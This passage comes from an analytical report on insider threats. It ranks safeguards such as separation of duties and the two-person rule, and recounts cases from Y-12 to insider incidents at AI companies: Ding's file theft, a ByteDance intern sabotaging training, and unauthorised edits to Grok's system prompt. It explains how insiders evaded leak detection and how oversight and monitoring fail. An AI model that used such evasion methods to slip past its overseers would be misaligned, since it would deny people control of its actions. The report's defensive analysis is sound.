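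There is no public evidence that Mobley ever tried to damage a plant. His colleagues should still have reported him, since a plant can easily check somebody who talks like that. But if they took his remarks for bluster and thought the plant was safe, they were right that it was safe, as far as anyone knows.

Many people stay silent partly because disasters are rare, so a worker who notices a colleague behaving oddly is usually right to assume an innocent explanation. If he reports it, he may damage the colleague's career, suffer retaliation, or find that managers favour the colleague and ignore him. These harms are likely and immediate, while the benefit is remote, and he can hope that someone else will make the report. Bunn and Sagan cite research that found systematic under-reporting of such signs.

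Moore and colleagues write that organisations ignored the warning signs in many sabotage cases, but Keeney and colleagues found that the insider faced consequences in 74 per cent of the cases in which somebody had noticed worrying behaviour. An employer may well have reprimanded a man for shouting at his colleagues without thinking to check what he was doing on the server.

### Which signs recur

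No single sign appears in all the best-known cases, and most have a common innocent explanation.

| Sign | Seen in | Not seen in | Usual innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance against the employer | Most of the computer saboteurs | Andreas Lubitz, Jérôme Kerviel | Almost everyone has one at some time |
| Unexplained wealth | Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen | Ana Montes, Lubitz | An inheritance or a partner's income |
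| Searches or visits outside normal work | Hanssen; Bruce Ivins, by the disputed case against him | Lubitz | Curiosity, or a heavy workload |
| Reluctance to take leave or hand over duties | Kerviel, Nick Leeson, John Rusnak | Lubitz, and saboteurs who were often absent | Ambition, or too few staff |
| Anomalies followed by odd explanations | Kerviel, Hanssen | Montes | Honest mistakes and muddle |

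Each sign fits some kinds of harm better than others. A rogue trader has to keep his false records up to date, so he risks being caught if he takes a holiday. Kerviel took only four days off in 2007. A saboteur has no such records to maintain and may hardly turn up to work. Unexplained wealth helps to identify people who sell secrets, but not people who give them away out of conviction. Grievances are common among saboteurs but are little help in spotting rogue traders, whose employers were often delighted with them. The survey after the Germanwings crash showed that depression is too common among pilots to identify a dangerous one.

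An odd explanation is probably the most useful sign in the table because someone can check it. Société Générale's staff could not have told from Kerviel's manner whether he was honest, but they could have called the counterparty he named, as they eventually did. Somebody at the FBI could have asked a technician whether connecting a printer required a password-cracking program. Because these checks concern facts, an innocent employee passes them quickly and may never know that anyone had doubts.

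A weak sign justifies this kind of quick second look, but not an accusation. Suppose 1 in 500 of the people marked is a threat, and checking each person takes one hour. The organisation then spends about 500 hours, less than a third of a working year, for each threat among those it checks. A full 200-hour investigation of each person would take 100,000 hours per threat, more than 50 working years. It would also put about 500 innocent people under suspicion for each guilty one, and some of them would suffer as Brian Kelley did at the CIA.

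The follow-up should also fit the warning sign. An employee with slurred speech may be drunk or a diabetic with low blood sugar, so a colleague helps more by asking whether he is all right than by filling in a security form. Moore and colleagues suggest offering disgruntled staff counselling and other help before punishing them, though they admit that their cases contain almost no evidence on whether this works.

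Several weak signs can add up to a strong one only if somebody keeps them together. Hanssen's hacking left no trace in his personnel or security file, and Hasan's bases threw away the details each time he moved. But a permanent file of colleagues' suspicions would harm innocent people and discourage reporting even further. A reasonable compromise is to record what happened and what the check found, but not guesses about the person's loyalty. The next reader would then see that an employee had a password-breaking program and that nobody had confirmed his reason for it.

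## Safeguards that worked, failed or backfired

Because most people who show a warning sign are innocent, organisations also use safeguards that apply to everyone in a post, such as splitting a job between two people or requiring holidays. Nobody seems to have tested these against serious insider crime in a controlled trial. The evidence comes from individual disasters and from two collections of cases that American researchers compiled to help protect nuclear sites.

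*Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities from Insiders* (Mullen, Davidson and Jones, 1980), written for the NRC, examined 115 thefts and acts of sabotage, 45 of them at places with strong security. RAND's *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990) analysed 62 crimes, mostly thefts from banks, armoured-car companies, post offices and museums. The researchers started with 97 cases but dropped 22, mainly for lack of information, and another 13 because the organisations would not discuss them. None of the victims had security comparable to that of an American nuclear weapons site. Both collections are therefore more useful for showing how safeguards fail than for measuring how often they do.

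### Vetting

Vetting people before giving them access can reveal a criminal record or a history of dishonesty, but not a later change in their intentions. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at the Luch nuclear institute in Podolsk, Russia, when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

Three of the organisations that Hoffman and colleagues studied had thoroughly screened the employees who later robbed them. One had given applicants a polygraph test and several questionnaires over time, hoping to catch liars contradicting themselves. Another of their cases is almost certainly the damage to nuclear fuel at Surry, where both culprits had served in the nuclear Navy and gone through full screening and a psychological test.

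Hoffman and colleagues report that Mullen's team thought better screening could have prevented only about 15 per cent of the cases it studied. Long service doesn't rule out the risk either. In the RAND cases, a little over half of the insiders had been in the job for three years or less, and a fifth for more than ten. The typical thief in the NRC study acted between his sixth and tenth year.

But both studies examined only people who got the job, not those whom vetting kept out, so these figures understate vetting's usefulness by an unknown amount.

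An insider can also undermine vetting. At one armoured-car company, a captain of the guards processed his son's application under a false name because the son had a criminal record in another state. The two then robbed an armoured car.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that whoever carries out an action does not also record or check it. Nick Leeson, who controlled his own back office, is the best-known example of what happens without it. At Daiwa Bank's New York branch, Toshihide Iguchi both traded bonds and kept the records of the branch's holdings, and he hid about $1.1 billion in losses for 11 years. The bank found out in 1995 because he confessed.

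An American naval aviation depot had the same weakness, because one man was responsible for both ordering and moving aircraft parts. He stole a part every two weeks for several years and passed the parts to a criminal organisation, which sold them to Iran. Hoffman and colleagues thought inventory checks might have caught him. Mullen and colleagues list the failure to separate and rotate duties among the five weaknesses that most often allowed insider crimes to succeed.

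This is good evidence because the cause is easy to trace. In each of these cases the culprit controlled the record, and somebody could have compared it with the money or the goods. Separating duties often fails where the checker depends on the person he checks, as when control staff accepted Jérôme Kerviel's explanations or John Rusnak supplied the exchange rates that staff used to value his trades. It also fails if one person can recruit accomplices in the other roles. A television announcer once rigged an American lottery draw with the help of a stagehand, a set designer and a lottery official, although Hoffman and colleagues say that this lottery had no protection against insiders.

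### Mandatory leave and rotation

Like a rogue trader, an embezzler has to keep up his false records, for instance by answering queries before a colleague does. If his employer makes him stay away for two weeks while somebody else does his whole job, the fraud is likely to come to light. In 1996 the Federal Reserve advised American banks to require people in sensitive posts to be absent for at least two consecutive weeks a year.

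One woman in the RAND cases was able to embezzle money from a state treasury for years because she refused to let anyone else learn her job. Hoffman and colleagues thought rotating supervisors would probably have prevented many of the conspiracies among employees, because security in 11 of the 12 had depended largely on trusting the people in charge.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. In recent surveys, the typical loss was roughly half as large at organisations with compulsory leave or job rotation as at those without. But the leave may not be the cause, because organisations that insist on it probably have other good controls as well. The difference may also not apply to larger crimes, because most of these frauds were ordinary embezzlement.

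Leave works as a safeguard only if the person is really away. Eugene Ludwig's inquiry into Allfirst found that Rusnak could trade from a laptop while on holiday. Leave does nothing to prevent a harm that takes ten minutes, and little to expose a spy, who can stop copying documents for a fortnight without being found out. Rotation has two further drawbacks. More people learn each secret, and an employer that moves a troublesome man to a new post may lose track of him, as the Army did with Nidal Hasan.

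### The two-person rule

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present, or to agree, before a dangerous action. American nuclear forces use it for their weapons, and banks use it for vaults. Part of the appeal is that if each person goes wrong 1 time in 1,000, and the two are independent, both go wrong only 1 time in a million.

The weak point is independence. Two people may plan a crime together, share a grievance against the same manager, or receive threats from the same gang. If p is the chance that one person goes wrong, and s is the share of such failures that strike both at once, then

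P(both) = s × p + (1 − s)² × p²

With p at 1 in 1,000 and s at one tenth, the first term is 0.0001 and the second about 0.0000008. Their sum is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures.

| Share of failures that strike everyone together | Two people both fail | Three people all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
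| 1 per cent | About 1 in 91,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 per cent | About 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |

If two people are likely to fail for the same reasons, adding a third gives almost no extra protection. An organisation gains much more by making the two less alike, for instance by choosing them from different departments with different managers.

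The RAND data do not give a clear value for s. Bunn and Sagan write that conspiracies among insiders made up about 10 per cent of the crimes, but the RAND report itself gives 12 of 62, or 19 per cent. In eight more crimes, several insiders worked with outsiders, and including these raises the share to 32 per cent. In the NRC study, 34 of the 115 cases were conspiracies, though some of these may have involved only one insider and an outsider.

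Whichever figure is right, it is the share of completed crimes that involved several people, whereas s is the chance that, when one of two partners goes wrong, the other does too. A high share is compatible with a two-person rule that works well, because strict enforcement could stop nearly everyone except conspirators and so push the share close to 100 per cent. This may be why conspiracies were more common at the well-protected sites in the NRC study (18 of 45 cases) than at the others (16 of 70).

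The RAND cases show that accomplices are not hard to find. In most of the 12 conspiracies, nobody needed a partner to reach what he stole, and the partners seem to have been there mainly for encouragement. A dishonest employee can also choose whom to ask. If each colleague has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing, his chance of finding an accomplice is 0.1 per cent if he can approach only one colleague, but about 2 per cent if he can approach 20. This calculation leaves out one benefit of requiring two people, which is the risk that somebody he approaches will report him. But when an airline cargo agent in the RAND cases asked a colleague to help him steal $5 million in cash, the colleague backed out and accepted $10,000 to keep quiet. Pairing people at random, at short notice, makes it harder to choose a partner.

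Bunn and Sagan report that many nuclear security systems are designed to stop only one insider, and that in a survey of nuclear security experts none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet in 1998 a group of employees at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Russia's security service said it foiled the attempt.

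In the Northern Bank robbery of December 2004, a gang defeated the two-person rule by coercion. It held both managers' families hostage, and the managers opened the vault as the rule required. Background checks could not have helped. The rule did make the robbery harder, because the gang had to control two households at once. The robbery would have been harder still if the gang could not have identified the second approver beforehand.

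Safeguards often fail simply because nobody applies them. A bank in Nevada had a policy that no employee could open the vault alone, but did not enforce it. Its vault manager pretended to lock up, came back late at night with two accomplices and took $2.7 million. A second person doesn't help if he can't see what is happening or can't intervene in time, as in the Japanese and Moroccan crashes in which a second pilot was in the cockpit.

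### Guards who add to the danger

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged American nuclear sites to hire more guards. Scott Sagan, co-author of the worst-practices guide, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards may produce less security. Extra guards help if an attacker has to defeat all of them, but if one corrupt guard can let the attacker in, each new hire adds to the risk. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, a force of ten has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one corrupt guard, and a force of a hundred has about a 10 per cent chance.

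One of the two bodyguards who killed Indira Gandhi was a long-serving favourite, and the other was newly added. In the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation's panel discussion *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said the two had conspired to be on duty together. So even a rule against leaving her alone with one guard would not have saved her.

In the RAND cases, guards accounted for 41 per cent of insider crimes at guarded targets. Guards usually control the alarms and can go anywhere the valuables are, and the study found that many of them did not follow adequate routines. It suggested better pay and relief from monotonous work. The figure doesn't show that these places would have been safer without guards, because nobody counted the thefts that the guards prevented.

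Sagan described two other ways extra protection can backfire. One is shirking, when each person relies on somebody else to act. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, an American plant in Tennessee that holds enough enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms. The guards had grown tired of a new system that produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work.

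The other is overcompensation, when people who feel safer take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but we don't know how often this happens at real sites.

Redundant equipment can be just as misleading. Matthew Bunn once visited a Russian institute where staff had to pass through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, to reach or leave a store of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Every employee knew this, so a thief among them could have chosen a Thursday to steal material.

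### The rigged tests at Y-12

An organisation can find such weaknesses by staging a mock attack, if the people under test don't know what is coming. Y-12 held one on 26 June 2003 to obtain realistic data for its security plan, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Shortly beforehand, two of the guards saw the computer simulations of all four scenarios. *Guards Cheated Nuke Security Drills* (2004) reported that the inspector general called the results "tainted and unreliable".

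Guards at Y-12 told inspectors that cheating on security tests had been going on since the mid-1980s. *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*, from the watchdog group POGO, quotes examples of what guards learned in advance, including which building and wall the attackers would choose and whether there would be a diversion. According to Bunn and Sagan, managers passed on such details up to three weeks ahead, replaced weaker guards with the best ones, and kept six or seven extra people armed and ready. Several participants said that defenders had disabled the sensors in their laser-tag gear so that hits would not register. Until 2003 the contractor, Wackenhut, received ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses for these exercises.

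The guards meant no harm to the plant, and the managers had a reason to want good scores. But the false results went into the plans for protecting the uranium and made the site look safer than it was.

After the nun's break-in, a security test at Y-12 leaked again before inspectors arrived in August 2012 to check what the guards knew. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) examined how this happened. Officials had sent the test in an encrypted email to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to the guard company, where it reached shift captains and their subordinates. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, they said they had treated it as a training aid and had not noticed the heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". The inspector general found their denials of cheating questionable but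 could not disprove them. The email had not told anyone to keep the test secret, so the leak may have been careless, but either way the test failed because the organisation being tested received it in advance.

### Reporting by colleagues

Tips expose around four in ten of the frauds in the fraud examiners' surveys, more than any other method does, and about half of the tips come from employees. No other safeguard has as much evidence that it finds ordinary fraud. But it depends on somebody noticing something odd and being willing to report it. In ten of the RAND cases, the insider committed the crime in front of colleagues without arousing suspicion, in some cases for years. One ring of baggage handlers who smuggled cocaine frightened the colleagues who knew about it into silence.

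Somebody also has to act on reports. In the Stanford discussion, the political scientist Amy Zegart said that several people had reported Nidal Hasan to his superiors before the Fort Hood shooting, and two had called him a ticking time bomb. His first email to Anwar al-Awlaki asked whether a Muslim soldier who killed fellow soldiers would be a martyr. The investigator who handled it came from a unit that dealt with waste and fraud, spent four hours searching databases, and reasoned that a man with something to hide would not have used his real name. Encouraging more reports would not have helped, because the reports and emails had already reached people who could have investigated him.

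### Limits on the damage one person can do

Caps on how much money a trader can commit or how many files an analyst can copy limit the harm a disloyal one can do, even if nobody has identified him or guessed his motive. Edward Snowden, whom American prosecutors charged in 2013 with leaking secrets from the National Security Agency but have never tried, was a systems administrator. According to the training presentation by Bunn and Sagan, he collected vast numbers of files with simple software, and his site in Hawaii had not yet installed the program that would have detected this. They quote James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence: "Our whole system is based on personal trust." One large technology company has since replaced most of its administrators' unrestricted accounts with automated tools, so fewer people have access they could misuse.

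Safeguards can also make stolen goods harder to use. More than half of the money stolen from the Northern Bank was in the bank's own notes, and within weeks the bank announced that it would replace them with notes in different colours. The robbers then had to spend or exchange the old notes quickly, before they became worthless. Nuclear suppliers can likewise ship uranium and plutonium in forms that need difficult chemical processing before they can be used in a bomb.

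A limit fails if the operator can falsify what it measures, as Kerviel did with his net position. It may also hinder an honest operator who needs to act fast. Some harms can't be limited this way because the job requires full control, as an airline pilot's does.

Organisations also neglect this kind of protection because preparing for damage means admitting that it could happen. In 2010 a Japanese prefecture planned a drill for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake. The national regulator advised against it because it would alarm residents, so the prefecture held a drill for heavy snow instead. The emergency plan at Fukushima Daiichi, where an earthquake and tsunami caused a severe accident in March 2011, reportedly described such an accident as "practically unthinkable".

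### What suspicion costs

Separation of duties and compulsory leave apply to everyone in a post, so they cast suspicion on nobody. Hunting for a particular traitor does, and it did the CIA serious harm under James Angleton, who ran its counter-intelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, warned Angleton of a Soviet mole in the agency and said Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. When Yuri Nosenko defected in 1964 and contradicted Golitsyn, this seemed to confirm the warning. The CIA held Nosenko without charge for more than three years, partly in a specially built cell, before it concluded that he was genuine and hired him as a consultant.

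Meanwhile the agency investigated dozens of its own officers but never proved that any of them was the mole. Several lost their jobs or their career prospects, and the agency later compensated some of them. Its officers also became reluctant to recruit Soviet sources, in case they were plants. Angleton had some reason to trust Golitsyn, whose information had helped to expose real spies in Europe. But he had accepted a theory that treated evidence against it as support. His methods also gave counter-intelligence a bad name within the CIA, and many people who have studied the Aldrich Ames case think this made the agency slower to look for a mole in the 1980s, when Ames was spying for the Soviet Union.

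In the 1990s, investigators trying to find out how China had obtained information about an American warhead came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999. That December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling secrets, but not for espionage, and he spent nine months in solitary confinement. He had in fact copied large amounts of classified data on to tapes, by his own account as a backup that would help him find consulting work later. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for the way the government had treated him. A Justice Department review criticised the investigators for concentrating on Los Alamos and Lee far too early, when many other people had access to the same information. People still dispute how far his ethnicity influenced the investigators, but Asian-American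 groups called on scientists to boycott the weapons laboratories. The FBI's pursuit of Brian Kelley at the same time followed a similar course.

Everyday monitoring may have a milder version of the same effect, because staff who feel treated as suspects may become resentful, and resentful staff are more likely to do harm and less likely to report others. Chelsea Manning, a soldier whom a court martial convicted in 2013 of leaking secret documents, reacted so badly when told that she would lose her weekly day off for lateness that others had to restrain her. She began downloading files three weeks later. The case is only suggestive, because she was reacting to a punishment rather than surveillance and had other reasons for distress. The security specialist Roger Johnston has estimated that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or make things worse,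 but this is a guess rather than a measurement.

Bunn and Sagan reply that reducing this resentment is neither difficult nor expensive. Managers can set up a complaints process that visibly leads to action, praise good work and deal with bullying bosses. An organisation could keep its monitoring and still remove much of the resentment. The cost argument is convincing, but the benefit is less certain. Bunn and Sagan accept that nobody knows how much grievances contribute to the gravest acts, such as nuclear theft or sabotage. Most of the computer saboteurs wanted revenge, but fair treatment would not have stopped Ana Montes. In the RAND cases, the great majority of insiders wanted money, and a grievance clearly played a part in only a handful of the 62 crimes.

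### Ranking the safeguards

The ranking below is a judgment that gives most weight to cases in which a missing safeguard clearly allowed the harm, or an existing one exposed or limited it. The ranking would change if anyone collected good data on disasters that did not happen.

| Rank | Safeguard | Strength of evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separation of duties, with records the operator can't change | Strong: traceable causes in many cases | Checkers may defer to the person they check |
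| 2 | Limits on damage | Fairly strong: works whatever the motive | Some jobs need full control |
| 3 | Reporting by colleagues | Strong for ordinary fraud, weak for rarer harms | Nobody may act on the report |
| 4 | Two-person rule | Moderate: sound arithmetic, few direct comparisons | Coercion and collusion |
| 5 | Mandatory leave and rotation | Moderate for frauds that need upkeep | Little use against quick harm or spying |
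| 6 | Vetting | Weak: many culprits passed it | Those it kept out are invisible |
| 7 | Remedies for grievances | Weak for grave acts | Many insiders have no grievance |

The clean record of the American nuclear forces isn't a reason to rank the two-person rule higher, because the locks on the weapons may explain that record. Vetting ranks low on evidence, but it would still be foolish to stop checking for criminal records, because an employer known not to check would attract worse applicants than those in either study.

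## Insider incidents inside AI companies so far

Few insider incidents at AI companies are publicly known, and only one has led to a conviction. Accounts of the others rest on a charge that has not yet gone to trial or on a company's statements about its own staff.

| Incident | What the insider misused, or allegedly misused | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Secrets: designs for AI supercomputers | Convicted of stealing trade secrets, now appealing |
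| Intern, ByteDance, 2024 | The training process | Company statements and a lawsuit; he reportedly denied it |
| Unnamed staff, xAI, 2025 | A live system: the instructions of the chatbot Grok | Company statements only |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Secrets: conversations in meeting rooms | Charged, pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Three researchers, OpenAI, 2026 | Secrets, according to OpenAI | Dismissed; they object |

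### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. People often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him.

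OpenAI says it used its own AI models to study the device, trace its origin and identify the employee who planted it. The evidence in the FBI's complaint is more ordinary. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says the new camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television. He also left a bag in another room containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder.

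For about a month, until 16 September, the engineer asked an AI productivity agent about meeting rooms and their calendars, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. An engineer might ask these questions to book a room, so they probably became useful evidence only after somebody found the recorder.

When the charge became public, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since said they recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI. In a filing of 23 November, they wrote that he had sorted the recordings by date, kept AI-generated transcripts of some, and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a "strategic partnership" with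 another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). None of this contradicts OpenAI's statement, which covered only weights, code and customer data.

The recordings date from throughout September, but the recorder behind the television was installed on about the 28th. If prosecutors are right, OpenAI found that recorder within two days but missed several weeks of earlier recording.

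The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan only with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. It does not allege espionage or theft of trade secrets, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out. Prosecutors have told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he was due to be interviewed for American citizenship on 6 November and has no covert ties to the Saudi government. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

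In mid-November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that the former OpenAI engineer had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign state. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said (Hindustan Times, *‘No spy story’*). But at the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), though the defence plans to ask for a delay. The evidence that he made recordings looks much stronger than the evidence about whom he made them for.

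### Linwei Ding and the Google files

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to help write the software that runs its AI supercomputers, so he had legitimate access to the designs he later took. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the March 2024 indictment. Google had software to detect confidential data leaving its network. According to prosecutors, Ding evaded it by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. He did this for nearly a year from May 2022. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

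While still at Google, he discussed becoming the chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. In December 2023, when he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the entrance to a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

Google nearly missed the theft. According to the indictment, it noticed that month that he was uploading more files and asked him why. He said he wanted evidence of the work he had done, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned, about 19 months after the first one, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. As in Jérôme Kerviel's case, staff had noticed an anomaly and accepted the explanation.

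In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his ruling that the evidence could not show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government when he copied the files. The trade-secret convictions stand, so the US Department of Justice's announcement of the jury's verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, is out of date only on the espionage counts.

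On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced former Google engineer Linwei Ding to one day less than 12 months for stealing AI trade secrets. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought that too low for the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

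Companies have made similar accusations in civil suits. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of OpenAI, sued a former engineer, alleging that he copied secrets about Grok before leaving to join OpenAI.

### Interference with training at ByteDance

Unlike theft, an insider's interference with training can damage the company's model, and his colleagues may spend weeks looking for a bug.

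In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Rumours had spread that he had disrupted work on 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and main language models were unaffected. In an internal notice that November, it said he had written and altered code to attack his team's training jobs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team divided its computing resources. It also sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

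ByteDance said the intern denied the attack and blamed other interns. The company's lawsuit contains only allegations, and no judgment on the facts is widely known. ByteDance also had an interest in making the damage sound small. Its claim for $1.1 million suggests a real loss, but one far smaller than rumoured.

Anonymous accusers wrote online that the intern attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, and that he changed his methods in response to what he heard. Nobody has proved this, but if it is true, he could follow the investigation into his own actions, as Robert Hanssen did.

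### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers users' questions on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Anyone who can edit that text can change the chatbot's behaviour for every user at once, without changing the model weights.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its instructions found one that told it to ignore sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said an employee who had worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed the instruction.

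On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, and had bypassed the review process for such changes. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor its answers around the clock.

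xAI didn't name either employee, and no outside investigator has confirmed its account. A company whose product has embarrassed it has an obvious reason to blame a rogue employee, as Union Carbide did after Bhopal. Musk had often spoken about attacks on white South Africans, so some critics doubted that the May change was a rogue act at all. That is only a suspicion, and Babuschkin had said that Musk played no part in the February one. Nor has xAI blamed staff for every failure. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the company attributed it to a faulty software update.

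Users noticed both changes quickly because they were crude. An instruction that made Grok describe one company's products slightly more favorably might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the prompt makes such a change easier to spot, but only if the published text is the one in use.

### Why theft dominates the record

Both criminal cases and most of the wider public record concern secrets, perhaps partly because theft is easier to prove than sabotage. Copied files and a hidden recorder are solid evidence, and prosecutors have long experience with trade-secret cases. Damaged training runs can look like ordinary bugs, and a company that finds a saboteur may prefer to dismiss him quietly. ByteDance spoke publicly about the intern two months after dismissing him, when rumours had spread. xAI could hardly have kept silent, because anyone on X could read Grok's answers.

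There is no public evidence that Ding, Alfozan or the ByteDance intern was responsible for approving, monitoring or grading an AI system's actions. The xAI employees come closest to being overseers, because they could rewrite a live model's instructions and so correct or corrupt its behaviour. The one who made the May change also bypassed the colleagues who should have reviewed it. But xAI has not said what either employee's job was, and it says the one who made the earlier change meant well.

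In no publicly known case has an overseer deliberately let a dangerous AI system act, for instance by approving a step they knew to be harmful. This is weak reassurance, because companies have had people watching capable AI agents for only a few years, and it would be hard to tell whether someone ignored an alert on purpose or missed it because they were tired.

### Three dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026, the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. No public information connects the dismissals to the arrest.

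The researchers published a letter describing the circumstances of their dismissal. They argued that such abrupt firings could leave other employees unsure what was allowed and weaken a culture in which researchers could raise safety concerns, The Straits Times reported.

The dispute is relevant to oversight because that is the researchers' field. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring AI models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. If OpenAI is right, people close to the oversight of AI broke its trust. If the researchers are right, the company has made the people who look for its models' faults more afraid to speak.

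Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a real rule and still receive a punishment that frightens others. Safety researchers may also run into such rules more often than most engineers, since they often need to compare findings with people at other companies and institutes. No independent body is known to have examined the evidence. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, breaking a rule on sensitive information is far less serious than causing a disaster, so the three do not belong in a count of trusted operators who did serious harm.

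### Staff who warned about security

OpenAI had earlier dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 after accusing him of leaking information. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had shared a document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

He thought the real cause of his dismissal was a memo he had written the year before, which called the company's protection against theft by foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". He had sent it to some board members after a security incident. By his account, the personnel department formally warned him for this, and later told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

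OpenAI replied that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his dismissal and that it disputed his description of its security. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives had told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined.

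William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers at the company could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not claim that anyone had done so.

Neither man's account is easy to check, because OpenAI has not published enough about its security in those years. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had installed fingerprint scanners and restricted which employees could know about or discuss sensitive projects. These changes suggest that its earlier security had room for improvement, though the company may also have been reacting to new threats, particularly from Chinese competitors. If the FBI is right, an engineer who was not authorized to use the executive conference room could still walk in and reach behind the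 television even after these changes.

### The insiders that companies do not claim to stop

Companies usually specify in their security rules which attackers the rules are meant to resist. OpenAI's rules cover malicious insiders, but that doesn't prove the company has met its requirements.

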